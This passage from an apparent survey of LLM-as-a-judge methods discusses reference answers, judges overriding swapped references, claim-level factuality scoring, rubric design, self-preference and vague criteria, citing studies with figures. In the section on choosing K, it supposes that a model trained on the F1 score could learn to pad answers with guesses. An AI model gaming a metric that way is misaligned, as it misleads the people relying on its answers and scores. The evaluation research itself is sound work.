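The average gain across all 11 judges is 4.2 points, slightly less than the 5.4 in the summary. When GPT-4o judged with references it had written itself, its average accuracy rose only from 86.8% to 87.6%. With RefMatch, where the judge picks the answer more similar to the reference, its accuracy fell to 84.6%. A reference helps little when the judge is as good as the model that wrote it, and matching answers to the reference can make the verdicts worse.

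References also raised the rate of agreement among the 11 judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. But a wrong reference can lead several judges to make the same mistake, so agreement between judges who share a reference is weak evidence that they are correct.

References also helped when the judge's verdicts were used for training. Shi and colleagues trained two small models on the models' own verdicts, with and without references from DeepSeek-V3. With references, the Llama model's score on length-controlled AlpacaEval rose from 67.5 to 73.1, and the Qwen model's from 65.1 to 70.0. Both models improved substantially on coding and math, while the Qwen model gained less on creative tasks. Length-controlled AlpacaEval doesn't adjust for markdown, so some of the gain could still come from style.

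### Who should write the reference

Krumdick and colleagues used questions with clear right and wrong answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each question. The researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions, with corrected references. Three people graded each of 1,200 answers from six models, marking an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. Five of the six models also served as judges.

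Agreement between judges and people is given as Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If a judge agrees with people 90% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by guessing, κ is 0.8. The table shows κ for pairs with one right and one wrong answer, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

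| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
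| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Human references helped everywhere, but the large gains were on questions the judge couldn't answer. Phi-4 did no better than guessing on those questions without a reference. With a human reference, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B did much better than GPT-4o without one.

A self-written reference helps when the judge's answer is right and usually hurts when it is wrong. GPT-4o gained 0.08 on questions it answered correctly and lost 0.14 on those it got wrong. It answered about 70% of the questions correctly, so the gains and losses roughly cancel. The method makes sense for questions the judge nearly always gets right, such as school arithmetic. On hard questions, the judge can end up treating its own guess as the correct answer. If it wrongly writes that water boils at 100 °C in Denver, the reference will support answer B and contradict answer A.

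The judges also passed their own wrong answers more often than those of other models. This gap was largest when the judge wrote its own reference or had none, and a human-written reference reduced it. Some of the gap may come from a lack of knowledge rather than self-preference, since the comparison lacks the control that Roytburg and colleagues used.

A person doesn't have to write the reference from scratch, however. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues gave all five judges several kinds of reference:

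| Reference | κ |
|---|---|
| Written by a human expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified by experts | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| Human reference edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error are 0.06 to 0.08, so the human references were at most moderately better than the verified ones. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that it is enough to verify a model's answer, which usually takes less work than writing one.

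Skipping the check is risky. By a rough calculation, which treats κ as if it could simply be averaged, a set of model-written references with a share w of wrong ones would be no better than no references when

0.61 × (1 − w) + 0.21 × w = 0.46,

which gives w = 37.5%. That is exactly the share of faulty references in the MT-Bench sample, although some of those had the right final answer and would have done less harm.

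Shi and colleagues found that even weak references helped a little. With references from Tulu-2-7B, a small and fairly old model, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 73.1%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 83.2% to 83.4%. Their datasets mostly test whether an answer follows instructions, and a mediocre answer may still show what the user was asking for. But in finance and math, a wrong final number in the reference makes every correct answer look wrong.

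They also tested whether human editing helps strong judges. An expert revised GPT-4o's references for 23 adversarial pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged, without seeing the answers being compared. GPT-4o's accuracy over the whole set rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or about five more correct pairs, so it still got most of the 23 pairs wrong with an edited reference. Three other judges improved by similar amounts.

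A judge given good reference material can agree closely with experts. *VADE* (2026), which builds finance and law tasks from professional sources, gave a judge a reference analysis, the supporting evidence and a list of items to score. One reviewer from each field graded 60 answers using the same material. The judge and the reviewers agreed on 96.7% of 632 items but only 81.7% of whole answers, because a single disputed item can fail an answer. Of the 30 answers the judge passed, the reviewers failed six. *VADE* didn't test the judge without the reference, so it's unclear how much of the agreement came from it.

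### When the judge overrules the reference

A judge given a reference answer can still grade by what it learned in training. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For the question "Who is Mowgli's main enemy in The Jungle Book?", they changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell and prepared one answer naming each. They told the judge to grade against the reference, so it should have passed the Shere Khan answer under the original reference and the Bing Russell answer under the swapped one.

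The experiment used four sets of factual questions and 13 judges. In a random swap, the wrong reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, often an absurd one. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that a person might give. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions on which most judges were least accurate.

| Judge | Original reference | Random swap | Loss | Loss with plausible swap |
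|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 points | 22.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 44.3 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% | 58.3% | 40.0 | 10.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 | 3.5 |

Judges can fail this test in opposite ways. After random swaps, GPT-4o passed only 14.0% of the answers that matched the swapped reference and rejected 85.5% of those that didn't. It graded as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. Qwen-3-4B-think graded as if agreeing with either was enough, passing 92.7% of the answers that matched the swapped reference and 76% of those that matched the original one. A judge that wrongly believes water boils at 100 °C everywhere would fail answer A despite a correct reference if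 it graded like GPT-4o, and would pass answer B if it graded like Qwen-3-4B-think.

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity doesn't solve the problem. This is true if capacity means parameter count and the models answer without a reasoning stage. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the loss on SciQ after random swaps grew with size, from 42.3 points for the 7B model to 49.3 for the 32B and 57.6 for the 72B.

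Results for other models don't support such a broad conclusion. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on SciQ, but its reasoning-trained version lost only 13.8. Size also seemed to help among the reasoning models, as the smaller Qwen-3-4B-think lost 40.0. With just three reasoning models from two companies, it's hard to separate the effects of size, reasoning and other training, but the evidence suggests that strong reasoning models can largely avoid this failure. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest judge in the study, so users of later or smaller models should run their own test.

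### How often real references get overruled

The swapped references were false, which makes the failure look more common than it would be in ordinary grading. A correct reference causes no conflict if it matches the judge's own answer, so the danger is limited to cases where it contradicts something the judge has learned incorrectly.

In another version of the experiment, Lee and colleagues used only questions the judge had answered wrongly, and replaced the correct reference with the judge's own wrong answer. On one set of general questions, the judges were about as accurate with the correct reference as with their own answer as the reference, so a reference that contradicted their answer doesn't seem to have made them less accurate. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that human references raised GPT-4o's κ from 0.30 to 0.83 on questions it had got wrong.

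Judges probably defer in these cases because they are less sure of the answer. They overruled swapped references more often when the references named a famous person rather than an obscure one, and when the question was about a fact that never changes rather than one that changes quickly. The main risk is therefore that a judge has learned a mistake so strongly that it overrules a correct reference. "Water boils at 100 °C" could be such a mistake, because it is one of the best-known facts in science but omits the effect of air pressure, which lowers the boiling point in Denver. Questions with a deliberately fictional premise carry a similar risk, as do questions whose answers differ between countries.

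Prompting gave GPT-4o only partial relief. The table shows its loss of accuracy, in percentage points, with different prompts.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | General questions (NQ-Open), random | General questions, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 37.3 | 13.0 |
| "Use only the reference" | 34.1 | 20.2 | 22.5 | 11.2 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 33.3 | 15.6 |
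| Reasoning first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 40.3 | 8.1 |
| Reasoning first, majority of several runs | 65.4 | 11.8 | 42.7 | 7.1 |

A strict instruction to grade only by the reference helped with absurd references but hardly at all with plausible ones. Asking the judge to reason first had nearly the opposite effect. With absurd references, GPT-4o often used the reasoning to explain why the reference couldn't be right, and all 50 explanations that Lee and colleagues inspected did so explicitly. With plausible swaps, reasoning and a majority vote roughly halved the loss on these two sets and reduced it by more than three quarters on the other two. Errors in real references look more like plausible swaps than absurd ones, so reasoning with a majority vote is probably the better choice for an older judge.

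Such a test takes little time to run before relying on a judge. It can use 50 questions, with each reference replaced by a believable wrong answer and two candidates written for each question, one matching the new reference and one matching the old. Failures on the two kinds of candidate need separate counts, because a judge that rejects everything still scores 50% on average.

### Wrong and outdated references

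Krumdick and colleagues found that judges sometimes identified a wrong reference and correctly passed an answer that contradicted it. But when judges passed an answer despite a wrong reference, it was usually by mistake, such as saying that the answer and the reference agreed when they didn't. More often, judges followed the wrong reference and failed correct answers.

An outdated reference can have the same effect. If the question asks who holds an office or what a tax rate is, a newer model may give the current answer and lose points, while an older model that repeats the old answer gets full marks. Storing the date and source with the reference and rechecking it before each round of grading helps prevent this.

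Always following the reference and freely overruling it both have drawbacks, so the judge can grade by the reference and separately report when it looks wrong. A person then reads only the reported cases. Another good reason to check a reference is that several strong models give the same answer and it contradicts the reference. The judge won't report an error that it shares with the reference.

### Good answers that differ from the reference

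Most questions allow more than one good answer. Someone could answer the Denver question correctly by saying that lower air pressure makes water boil at a lower temperature, without giving a number. A judge with "95 °C" in its reference may fail that answer for omitting the number, though the user never asked for one.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives an idea of how often this happens with questions about statutes. The judge and two human raters graded GPT-4o's answers against an official answer, and agreed in 88.3% of cases. In 10.8% of cases the judge failed an answer that the raters accepted, often because it was consistent with the official answer but less specific, and in 0.9% it accepted an answer that they failed. The judge therefore failed 15% of the answers that the raters considered correct, and its grades gave GPT-4o an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 72.0% from the raters' grades.

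A long reference answer can create a new length bias, because a system that writes short answers will leave out more of its details than one that writes everything it knows. A partial solution is to mark each fact in the reference as essential or optional, and to penalize an answer for getting an optional fact wrong but not for omitting it. In the Denver example, an answer must say that the boiling point is lower. It can leave out the exact temperature, but a wrong temperature counts as an error.

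Using several references also allows for more variety, but how they are combined matters. When Shi and colleagues put three references in one prompt, accuracy over four datasets fell from 78.2% with a single reference to 76.2% or 74.8%, depending on the instructions. Giving the judge one reference at a time and taking a majority vote worked better, raising accuracy over all five datasets from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. The gain may have been so small because references from several language models are probably too similar to represent all the good answers.

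*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts the reference to each answer under review. An adapted reference can follow an unusual but valid approach that a fixed one would miss. It can also inherit the answer's errors. If a model revises answer B and leaves the claim about heat loss in place, the judge will find that B agrees with the reference. The fidelity checks for rewritten answers would help here, except that the revision should remove false claims rather than preserve them.

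### When the reference's style becomes the standard

A judge given a full reference answer may treat its length, tone and layout as part of what to look for. RefEval encourages this to some extent by telling the judge to discourage material beyond what the reference contains, and to compare how closely an answer matches a "helpful, accurate, and natural response". If the reference is 40 words long, an answer that adds a useful tip about cooking time could lose to one that doesn't.

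Shi and colleagues describe RefMatch as a "semantic and stylistic matcher", but its prompt tells the judge to disregard similarities in wording and format if an answer doesn't meet the instruction's requirements. When two answers both meet them, the rule doesn't stop the judge from choosing the one that looks more like the reference. A bulleted reference could therefore favour systems that write in bullets. Language models write most references, so the systems most like the model that wrote the reference may also have an advantage.

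In pointwise grading, attaching a score to the reference could cause a similar problem. If the prompt presents the reference as an example of a 5 out of 5, the judge may reserve the top score for answers that resemble it. Labelling the same text 4 out of 5 could raise the scores of other answers even though their quality hasn't changed. Defining the scores in words and showing the reference without a score is safer. If scored examples are necessary, regrading a small sample with different labels will show how much the labels affect the scores.

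The simplest protection is to write the reference as a few plain sentences of fact. This removes most of the style a judge could copy, though the length still varies with the number of facts. The prompt can also say what the reference is for:

> Grade whether the answer's factual claims agree with the reference. Use the reference even if you would have answered differently, but add "check reference" if you think the reference is wrong. The answer does not need the same wording, length or layout. True details that the reference leaves out are not errors.

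This wording addresses the failures above but is untested, and the last sentence requires the judge to decide what is true without help.

Matched pairs can show whether the reference's style affects the verdicts. The judge grades the same pairs twice, once with a markdown reference and once with a plain-prose reference that contains the same facts. If the signed bias score is +0.50 with the markdown reference and +0.20 with the plain one, the reference's layout accounts for 0.30 of the score. The remaining +0.20 is a preference for markdown that persists with a plain reference.

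## Grading claim by claim or criterion by criterion

When a judge gives one overall grade, a neat layout can make up for a wrong fact, and readers can't tell from the grade that this happened. Atomic grading replaces the overall grade with many small verdicts, which a program adds up.

In claim checking, a language model splits the answer into single claims, and a checker compares each one with a source. In rubric grading, someone writes yes-or-no criteria, and the judge applies each criterion to each answer. These criteria are specific to the question, unlike the generic five-criterion prompt in *Judging the Judges*.

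Checking each claim in an answer can catch any false statement, but it doesn't detect what the answer leaves out. Grading against a rubric of what a good answer should contain catches those omissions, though it can miss errors that nobody expected.

Claim-by-claim grading also hides more of an answer's presentation from the judge than rubric grading does. The judge checks "Water boils at exactly 100 °C everywhere on Earth" without seeing B's headings, bullets or "There is no doubt about it". In rubric grading, the judge usually reads the whole formatted answer for every criterion, so the presentation can still influence each verdict.

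### Splitting an answer into claims

The best-known procedures date from 2023 and 2024. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced *FActScore*, which splits biographies into short facts and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58%. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, replaced Wikipedia with web searches. Their system, SAFE, works in four steps:

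1. A language model splits the answer into single facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "there" with "in Denver".
3. It discards facts that have nothing to do with the question.
4. It searches Google for each remaining fact and decides whether the results support it.

SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. Wei and colleagues examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76.

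The basic measure is precision, P = supported claims / all claims. In the claim table from the section on rewriting, all six of answer A's claims are right and all three of answer B's are wrong, so their precision is 100% and 0%, regardless of how the answers are presented.

That result depends on the splitter, which can go wrong in several ways:

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missed claim | The splitter skips two of the three false claims in a 12-claim answer | Precision rises from 75% to 90% |
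| Split too finely | "Denver's thin air carries heat away" also yields "Denver's air is thin" | B gets credit for one true claim in four |
| Lost context | "Water boils there at roughly 95 °C" becomes "Water boils at roughly 95 °C" | A true claim becomes false |
| Lost hedge | "It might take a few more minutes" becomes "It takes a few more minutes" | A answers for a claim it didn't make |

Dropping hedges when splitting an answer into claims hurts only cautious writers, because confident answers have none to lose. Splitting also hides overconfidence, because "There is no doubt about it" states no fact that a search could check. Each claim should therefore keep the degree of certainty it had in the answer. The two-way fidelity check for rewritten answers also works here, with the list of claims in place of the rewrite. Planting known errors in answers shows how many the splitter misses.

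### How K decides the winner

Precision alone favours short answers, since a single true sentence scores 100%. To reward completeness, Wei and colleagues added a recall term, based on a number K of supported claims that a full answer should contain:

R = min(supported / K, 1)

F1 at K = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a short answer makes 4 claims, all right, and a long one makes 12, of which 9 are right.

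| Answer | P | R at K = 4 | F1 at K = 4 | R at K = 12 | F1 at K = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Long | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The short answer wins when K is 5 or less and the long one wins when K is 6 or more, so choosing K also means choosing which length to favor.

With S supported claims out of N, and K at least as large as S, the formula simplifies to

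F1 at K = 2S / (N + K).

While S is below K, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being right is more than half the current score. The short answer scores 0.50 at K = 12, so adding any claim with more than a 25% chance of being right would raise its expected score. A model trained on this score could therefore learn to add guesses to its answers.

Padding that adds no claims doesn't raise the score, which is an improvement over judges that favor longer answers. But padding with true facts can. If answer B kept its three false claims and added nine true ones about Denver and boiling water, it would score 0.75 at K = 12, while A, with its six correct claims, scores 0.67. SAFE's relevance filter would remove some of the nine, but probably not true remarks about cooking at altitude.

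It is safest to choose K from the question, before anyone has seen the answers. Wei and colleagues reported results for K = 64, the median number of facts in the models' answers, and K = 178, the maximum. Taking K from the models' answers makes their usual length the standard, but a cook who asks about pasta in Denver may need only four facts.

### A rubric for the Denver question

A rubric removes the need to choose K because its author lists the facts that matter. The author can also give some facts more weight than others, whereas claim checking counts a trivial fact as much as the central one.

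| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that water boils below 100 °C in Denver | +4 | Yes | No |
| Gives lower air pressure as the reason | +3 | Yes | No |
| States that pasta cooks more slowly in cooler water | +2 | Yes | No |
| Tells the reader to expect a longer cooking time | +1 | Yes | No |
| Gives a false cause for the slow cooking | −4 | No | Yes |

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework, use this formula for rubrics with at least one positive weight:

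score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Answer A scores 10/10, or 1.00. Answer B scores −4/10, which is set to 0. Neither B's layout nor the "I think" in A affects the score.

The negative criterion matters because a rubric that rewards only what is present favours long answers. A writer could give the correct explanation and then add that thin air cools the pot, that Denver's water toughens pasta, and that the packet may be old. This answer meets all four positive criteria, so it would score 1.00, the same as A, if the rubric had no negative criterion. The negative criterion lowers its score to 0.60.

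Judges may apply a criterion against excessive length poorly. Rao and Callison-Burch built a set of 100 chatbot conversations, some of which deliberately combine good and bad qualities, such as a factually wrong answer in natural prose. Gemini 3 Flash identified 70% of the answers labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. If the task calls for a word limit, a program can check it more reliably.

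### Current benchmarks and separate calls

Many recent benchmarks use rubrics, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys several of them. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, has 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians. LexRubric has 12,337 expert-written criteria for Chinese legal tasks, and PaperBench divides the reproduction of machine-learning papers into 8,316 items. The reasoning benchmark *GIM* (2026) requires each criterion to be clear, measurable and independent of the others, and to test exactly one thing. Its rubrics include negative criteria, and five judges grade every answer.

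A judge can apply a whole rubric in one call or use a separate call for each criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls as its main method to prevent the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion carries over to the next. Autorubric also makes separate calls. It requires a short explanation for each verdict and lets the judge reply that it cannot assess a criterion. With five criteria, three judges and 1,000 answers, grading each criterion separately takes 15,000 calls.

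*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in 12 judges that scored essays on several traits, using the correlation that remains between a judge's trait scores after a statistical model accounts for how good the essay is. On two sets of essays, the judges' median correlations were 0.19 and 0.37. The two human raters had correlations of 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The judges showed a halo effect, but it was mostly smaller than the human raters'.

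Separate calls stop one verdict from influencing the next, but the judge still sees the answer's presentation in every call. If B's headings make the judge slightly more lenient, they can do so in all five calls.

### Whether small checks reduce presentation bias

The direct test would be to grade the same matched pairs twice, once with an overall score and once with atomic criteria, and compare the signed bias scores. Nobody seems to have published that experiment, so the evidence comes from studies of related questions.

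The closest evidence concerns length. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six versions of two models answer 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams and then grade all the answers. Most questions had an official answer, scoring criteria or both. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 520 characters per answer and GPT-5.6 Luna about 230, but their average scores were nearly equal, at 0.875 and 0.868.

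Within a single question, longer answers did tend to score higher, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. Lin attributes this to completeness, since answers that cover more criteria are usually longer. This explanation is plausible, but the two models' answers differ in content as well as length. If Sonnet 5's answers were slightly worse and their length made up the difference, the averages would look the same. No human examiner graded the answers to rule this out.

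Lin also removed parts of the scoring guide for 12 of the questions. Reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers, was 0.88 with the full guide, 0.89 with the official answer but no criteria, and 0.63 with neither. The criteria therefore added almost nothing to reliability once the judge had the official answer.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion. When Claude judges gave free-form verdicts on a set of reports, they passed every correct one, but they also passed 75% to 100% of those that left out a finding. The prompt hadn't told them to check for completeness. When they were given checks, it made little difference whether they answered them one by one or read them as a single paragraph. Together, the two studies suggest that much of a rubric's benefit comes from telling the judge what a correct answer contains,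 and less from dividing the grade into parts.

Wording can still affect grades when the judge uses a rubric. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and Tang, 2026), Qwen 2.5-72B graded short science answers, and replacing words in an answer with synonyms affected the results. The model agreed strongly with experts when there were only two possible grades, but agreement fell as the scale became finer, which is a reason to use yes-or-no criteria.

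Chen, Han and colleagues report that rubrics improve judges' accuracy on ordinary examples but lower it on adversarial ones, where answers look better than they are. A judge that focuses on the listed criteria may overlook an error they don't cover.

### Self-preference with objective criteria

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether judges favour their own answers even when every criterion is objective. Twelve models both wrote and judged answers on two benchmarks. IFEval has instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each hidden unit test became a criterion that the judge had to assess by reading the code.

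For the criteria an answer actually failed, they counted how often the judge wrongly passed it. The self-preference ratio is

(wrong passes for the judge's own answers) / (wrong passes for answers by unrelated models),

with both as rates. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a judge that is lenient with everyone also gets 1.

| Judge | Own failed code passed | Others' failed code passed | Ratio, code | Ratio, IFEval |
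|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 1.3 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those results were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.5 is based on only 32 failed instructions. The code results are much stronger.

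GPT-5's code rarely fails, so its failures may be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues used only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own code 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. It may favor its own code, or it may overlook the same special cases when judging the code that it overlooked when writing it. Roytburg and colleagues' control, which substitutes another model's similar mistake, would help separate these explanations.

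The study also compared grading methods, using nine open-weight judges on IFEval. Given the same criteria, the judge either assessed them one per call, assessed them all in one call, gave a single overall score for the fraction the answer met, or chose the better of two answers. Self-preference was clearly worst in the pairwise comparison. The overall score did about as well as the first two methods, and assessing one criterion per call produced slightly more self-preference than assessing them all together. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for the judge to excuse a failure in its own answer. Separate calls may therefore reduce the halo effect while slightly increasing self-preference.

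Self-preference on code was worse for longer answers, perhaps because mistakes are harder to find in long programs. The average ratio was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers and 5.3 for the longest.

On HealthBench, where criteria are more subjective, the study compared each judge's grades with the majority vote of five judges. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100, relative to how it graded other models, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Llama 4 Maverick showed no such effect. An error of four or five points can change the order of the best models on a leaderboard.

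Taking the majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio on GPT-5's own code from 20.2 to 4.2. On IFEval, dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed also reduced self-preference. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort barely changed its ratio on IFEval, which was 1.7 at low effort and 1.6 at high effort.

### Vague criteria and unstable verdicts

"Explains the cause adequately" is a poor criterion for the Denver question because two careful graders could apply it differently. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have several meanings, from vague ones, which have a clear meaning but a fuzzy boundary. An OpenAI rubric for political bias, for example, uses "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification", which political traditions understand differently. A judge has to choose one reading, and its yes or no doesn't show which one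 it chose.

Disagreement between judges is a sign of such criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges apply 931 criteria to research reports. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on 14% to 15% of those about listing items or depth of coverage. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed criteria made a judge less sensitive to changes in the prompt but barely improved its ability to tell answers apart.

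*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of rubric wording, found that a simple model could predict judges' verdicts better than chance from the text of the criteria alone, without the answers. Some of this predictability is harmless, because answers fail difficult criteria more often. The study attributes part of it to ambiguous wording but doesn't establish the cause.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proposes two tests that anyone can run on a rubric. Rewriting the criteria without changing their meaning should leave the verdicts the same. Making the criteria more lenient should change verdicts mostly from fail to pass, by an amount that fits how much more lenient the criteria are. According to Chen, Han and colleagues, judges broadly fail tests of this kind.

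Yes-or-no criteria avoid one problem with numbered scales, which is that the numbers themselves can influence judges. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of scales, kept each level's description, and then converted the scores back. Agreement fell in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, use sensitivity to wording as a measure of doubt. Their method has three steps:

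1. The judge applies each criterion six times, with a different paraphrase of the checking prompt each time. The majority decides the verdict.
2. The program measures how far the share of yes verdicts is from that majority verdict. Five yeses out of six give a distance of 1/6.
3. It compares this distance with those from about 2,000 checks whose correct answers are known, where the distance is from the correct answer. The criterion's weight is

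weight = (1 + number of known checks with at least this distance) / (1 + number of known checks).

A unanimous verdict has a distance of 0 and gets a weight of 1. If 300 of the 2,000 known checks had a distance of at least 1/6, a verdict with one dissent would get a weight of 301/2,001, or about 0.15. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, this raised agreement with human choices from 63.3% to 69.8% on research questions, and from 62.5% to 75.9% on a hard test set for following precise instructions. A majority vote with equal weights reached 64.5% and 68.2%, so voting accounts for only part of the gain. The method gives less weight to verdicts that change with the prompt, probably including many about tone and helpfulness. It can't catch a mistake that the judge makes every time. If the judge always accepted the claim that water boils at 100 °C everywhere,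 that verdict would keep its full weight.

### Criteria that reward style

A rubric can build presentation bias into the grade even if the judge applies it perfectly. A model that knew only the Denver question might write these criteria:

| Criterion | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies a cause | Yes | Yes |
| Discusses the boiling point of water | Yes | Yes |
| Uses headings or lists to organize the answer | No | Yes |
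| Avoids vague or uncertain language | No | Yes |
| Ends with a clear conclusion | No | Yes |

All ten verdicts are correct, yet A scores 40% and B scores 100%. The first two criteria check only whether an answer mentions a topic, not whether its claim about the topic is true. The other three reward the same features that made B attractive.

Model-written rubrics often have this fault. Chen, Han and colleagues report that these rubrics focus on surface features such as format and length, and neglect requirements the user left unstated. Pan and colleagues measured the effect using RubricBench, a set of answer pairs with human-checked rubrics. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human choice, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%.

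| Judge | Human-checked rubric | With uncertainty weights | Model-written rubric | With uncertainty weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.0% | 80.2% | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 79.1% | 81.9% | 53.8% | 55.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 80.3% | 81.8% | 55.8% | 56.9% |

The choice of rubric changed the results by about 25 points, while the better weighting changed them by 1 to 3. With the model-written rubrics, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as chance.

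Results also depend on chance, since a model may write a different rubric each time. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) had models write rubrics for tasks that invite answers designed to exploit those rubrics. On 27 of 45 hard tasks, the outcome for Claude Opus depended on which of its rubrics the test used. Changing the judge altered the score comparison in only 4 of 60 cases.

Model-written criteria can also be too demanding. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, hand-written checks passed at least 95.8% of correct reports, while model-written checks passed at most 4.2%, mostly because the model-written ones checked for content that the task didn't require. On a larger set, allowing each report one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. Removing the unfair checks is better, because a looser threshold also makes it easier for bad reports to pass.

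*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair generated rubrics. A model first writes criteria after seeing eight sample answers. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The procedure discards criteria that duplicate others or favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. It repeats these steps until too many new proposals are rejected. The average rubric grows from about 7 criteria to about 20.

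| Rubric, tested on JudgeBench | GPT-4o as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| Repaired and reweighted | 73.3% | 64.8% |

The first kind of rubric was worse than no rubric. JudgeBench consists of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, math and coding, where criteria such as "organizes the answer clearly" do little to identify the right answer. The repair helped both judges, but one of its filters could let in presentation bias. That filter tests whether a criterion favours the stronger model, and stronger models often write more polished answers, so a criterion that rewards polish could pass.

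The last step reduces the weight of overlapping criteria. If m equally weighted criteria have equal variance and a correlation of ρ with each other, they contain about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five criteria with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.7. Without a correction, a rubric that lists "clear structure", "easy to follow" and "well organized" counts one quality three times, and a single criterion about the physics can't outweigh it.

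Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), by contrast, keep overlapping criteria in *Many Voices, One Reward*. They have a model write criteria in five roles (user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist) and remove only exact duplicates, reasoning that a requirement several roles mention is probably important. In their example, a user asks for an analysis of the strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A rubric from a single role rewarded answers for listing all the companies, so a brief, superficial list could pass. The five-role rubric rewarded an answer that explained why the request was impractical and proposed a way to narrow it.

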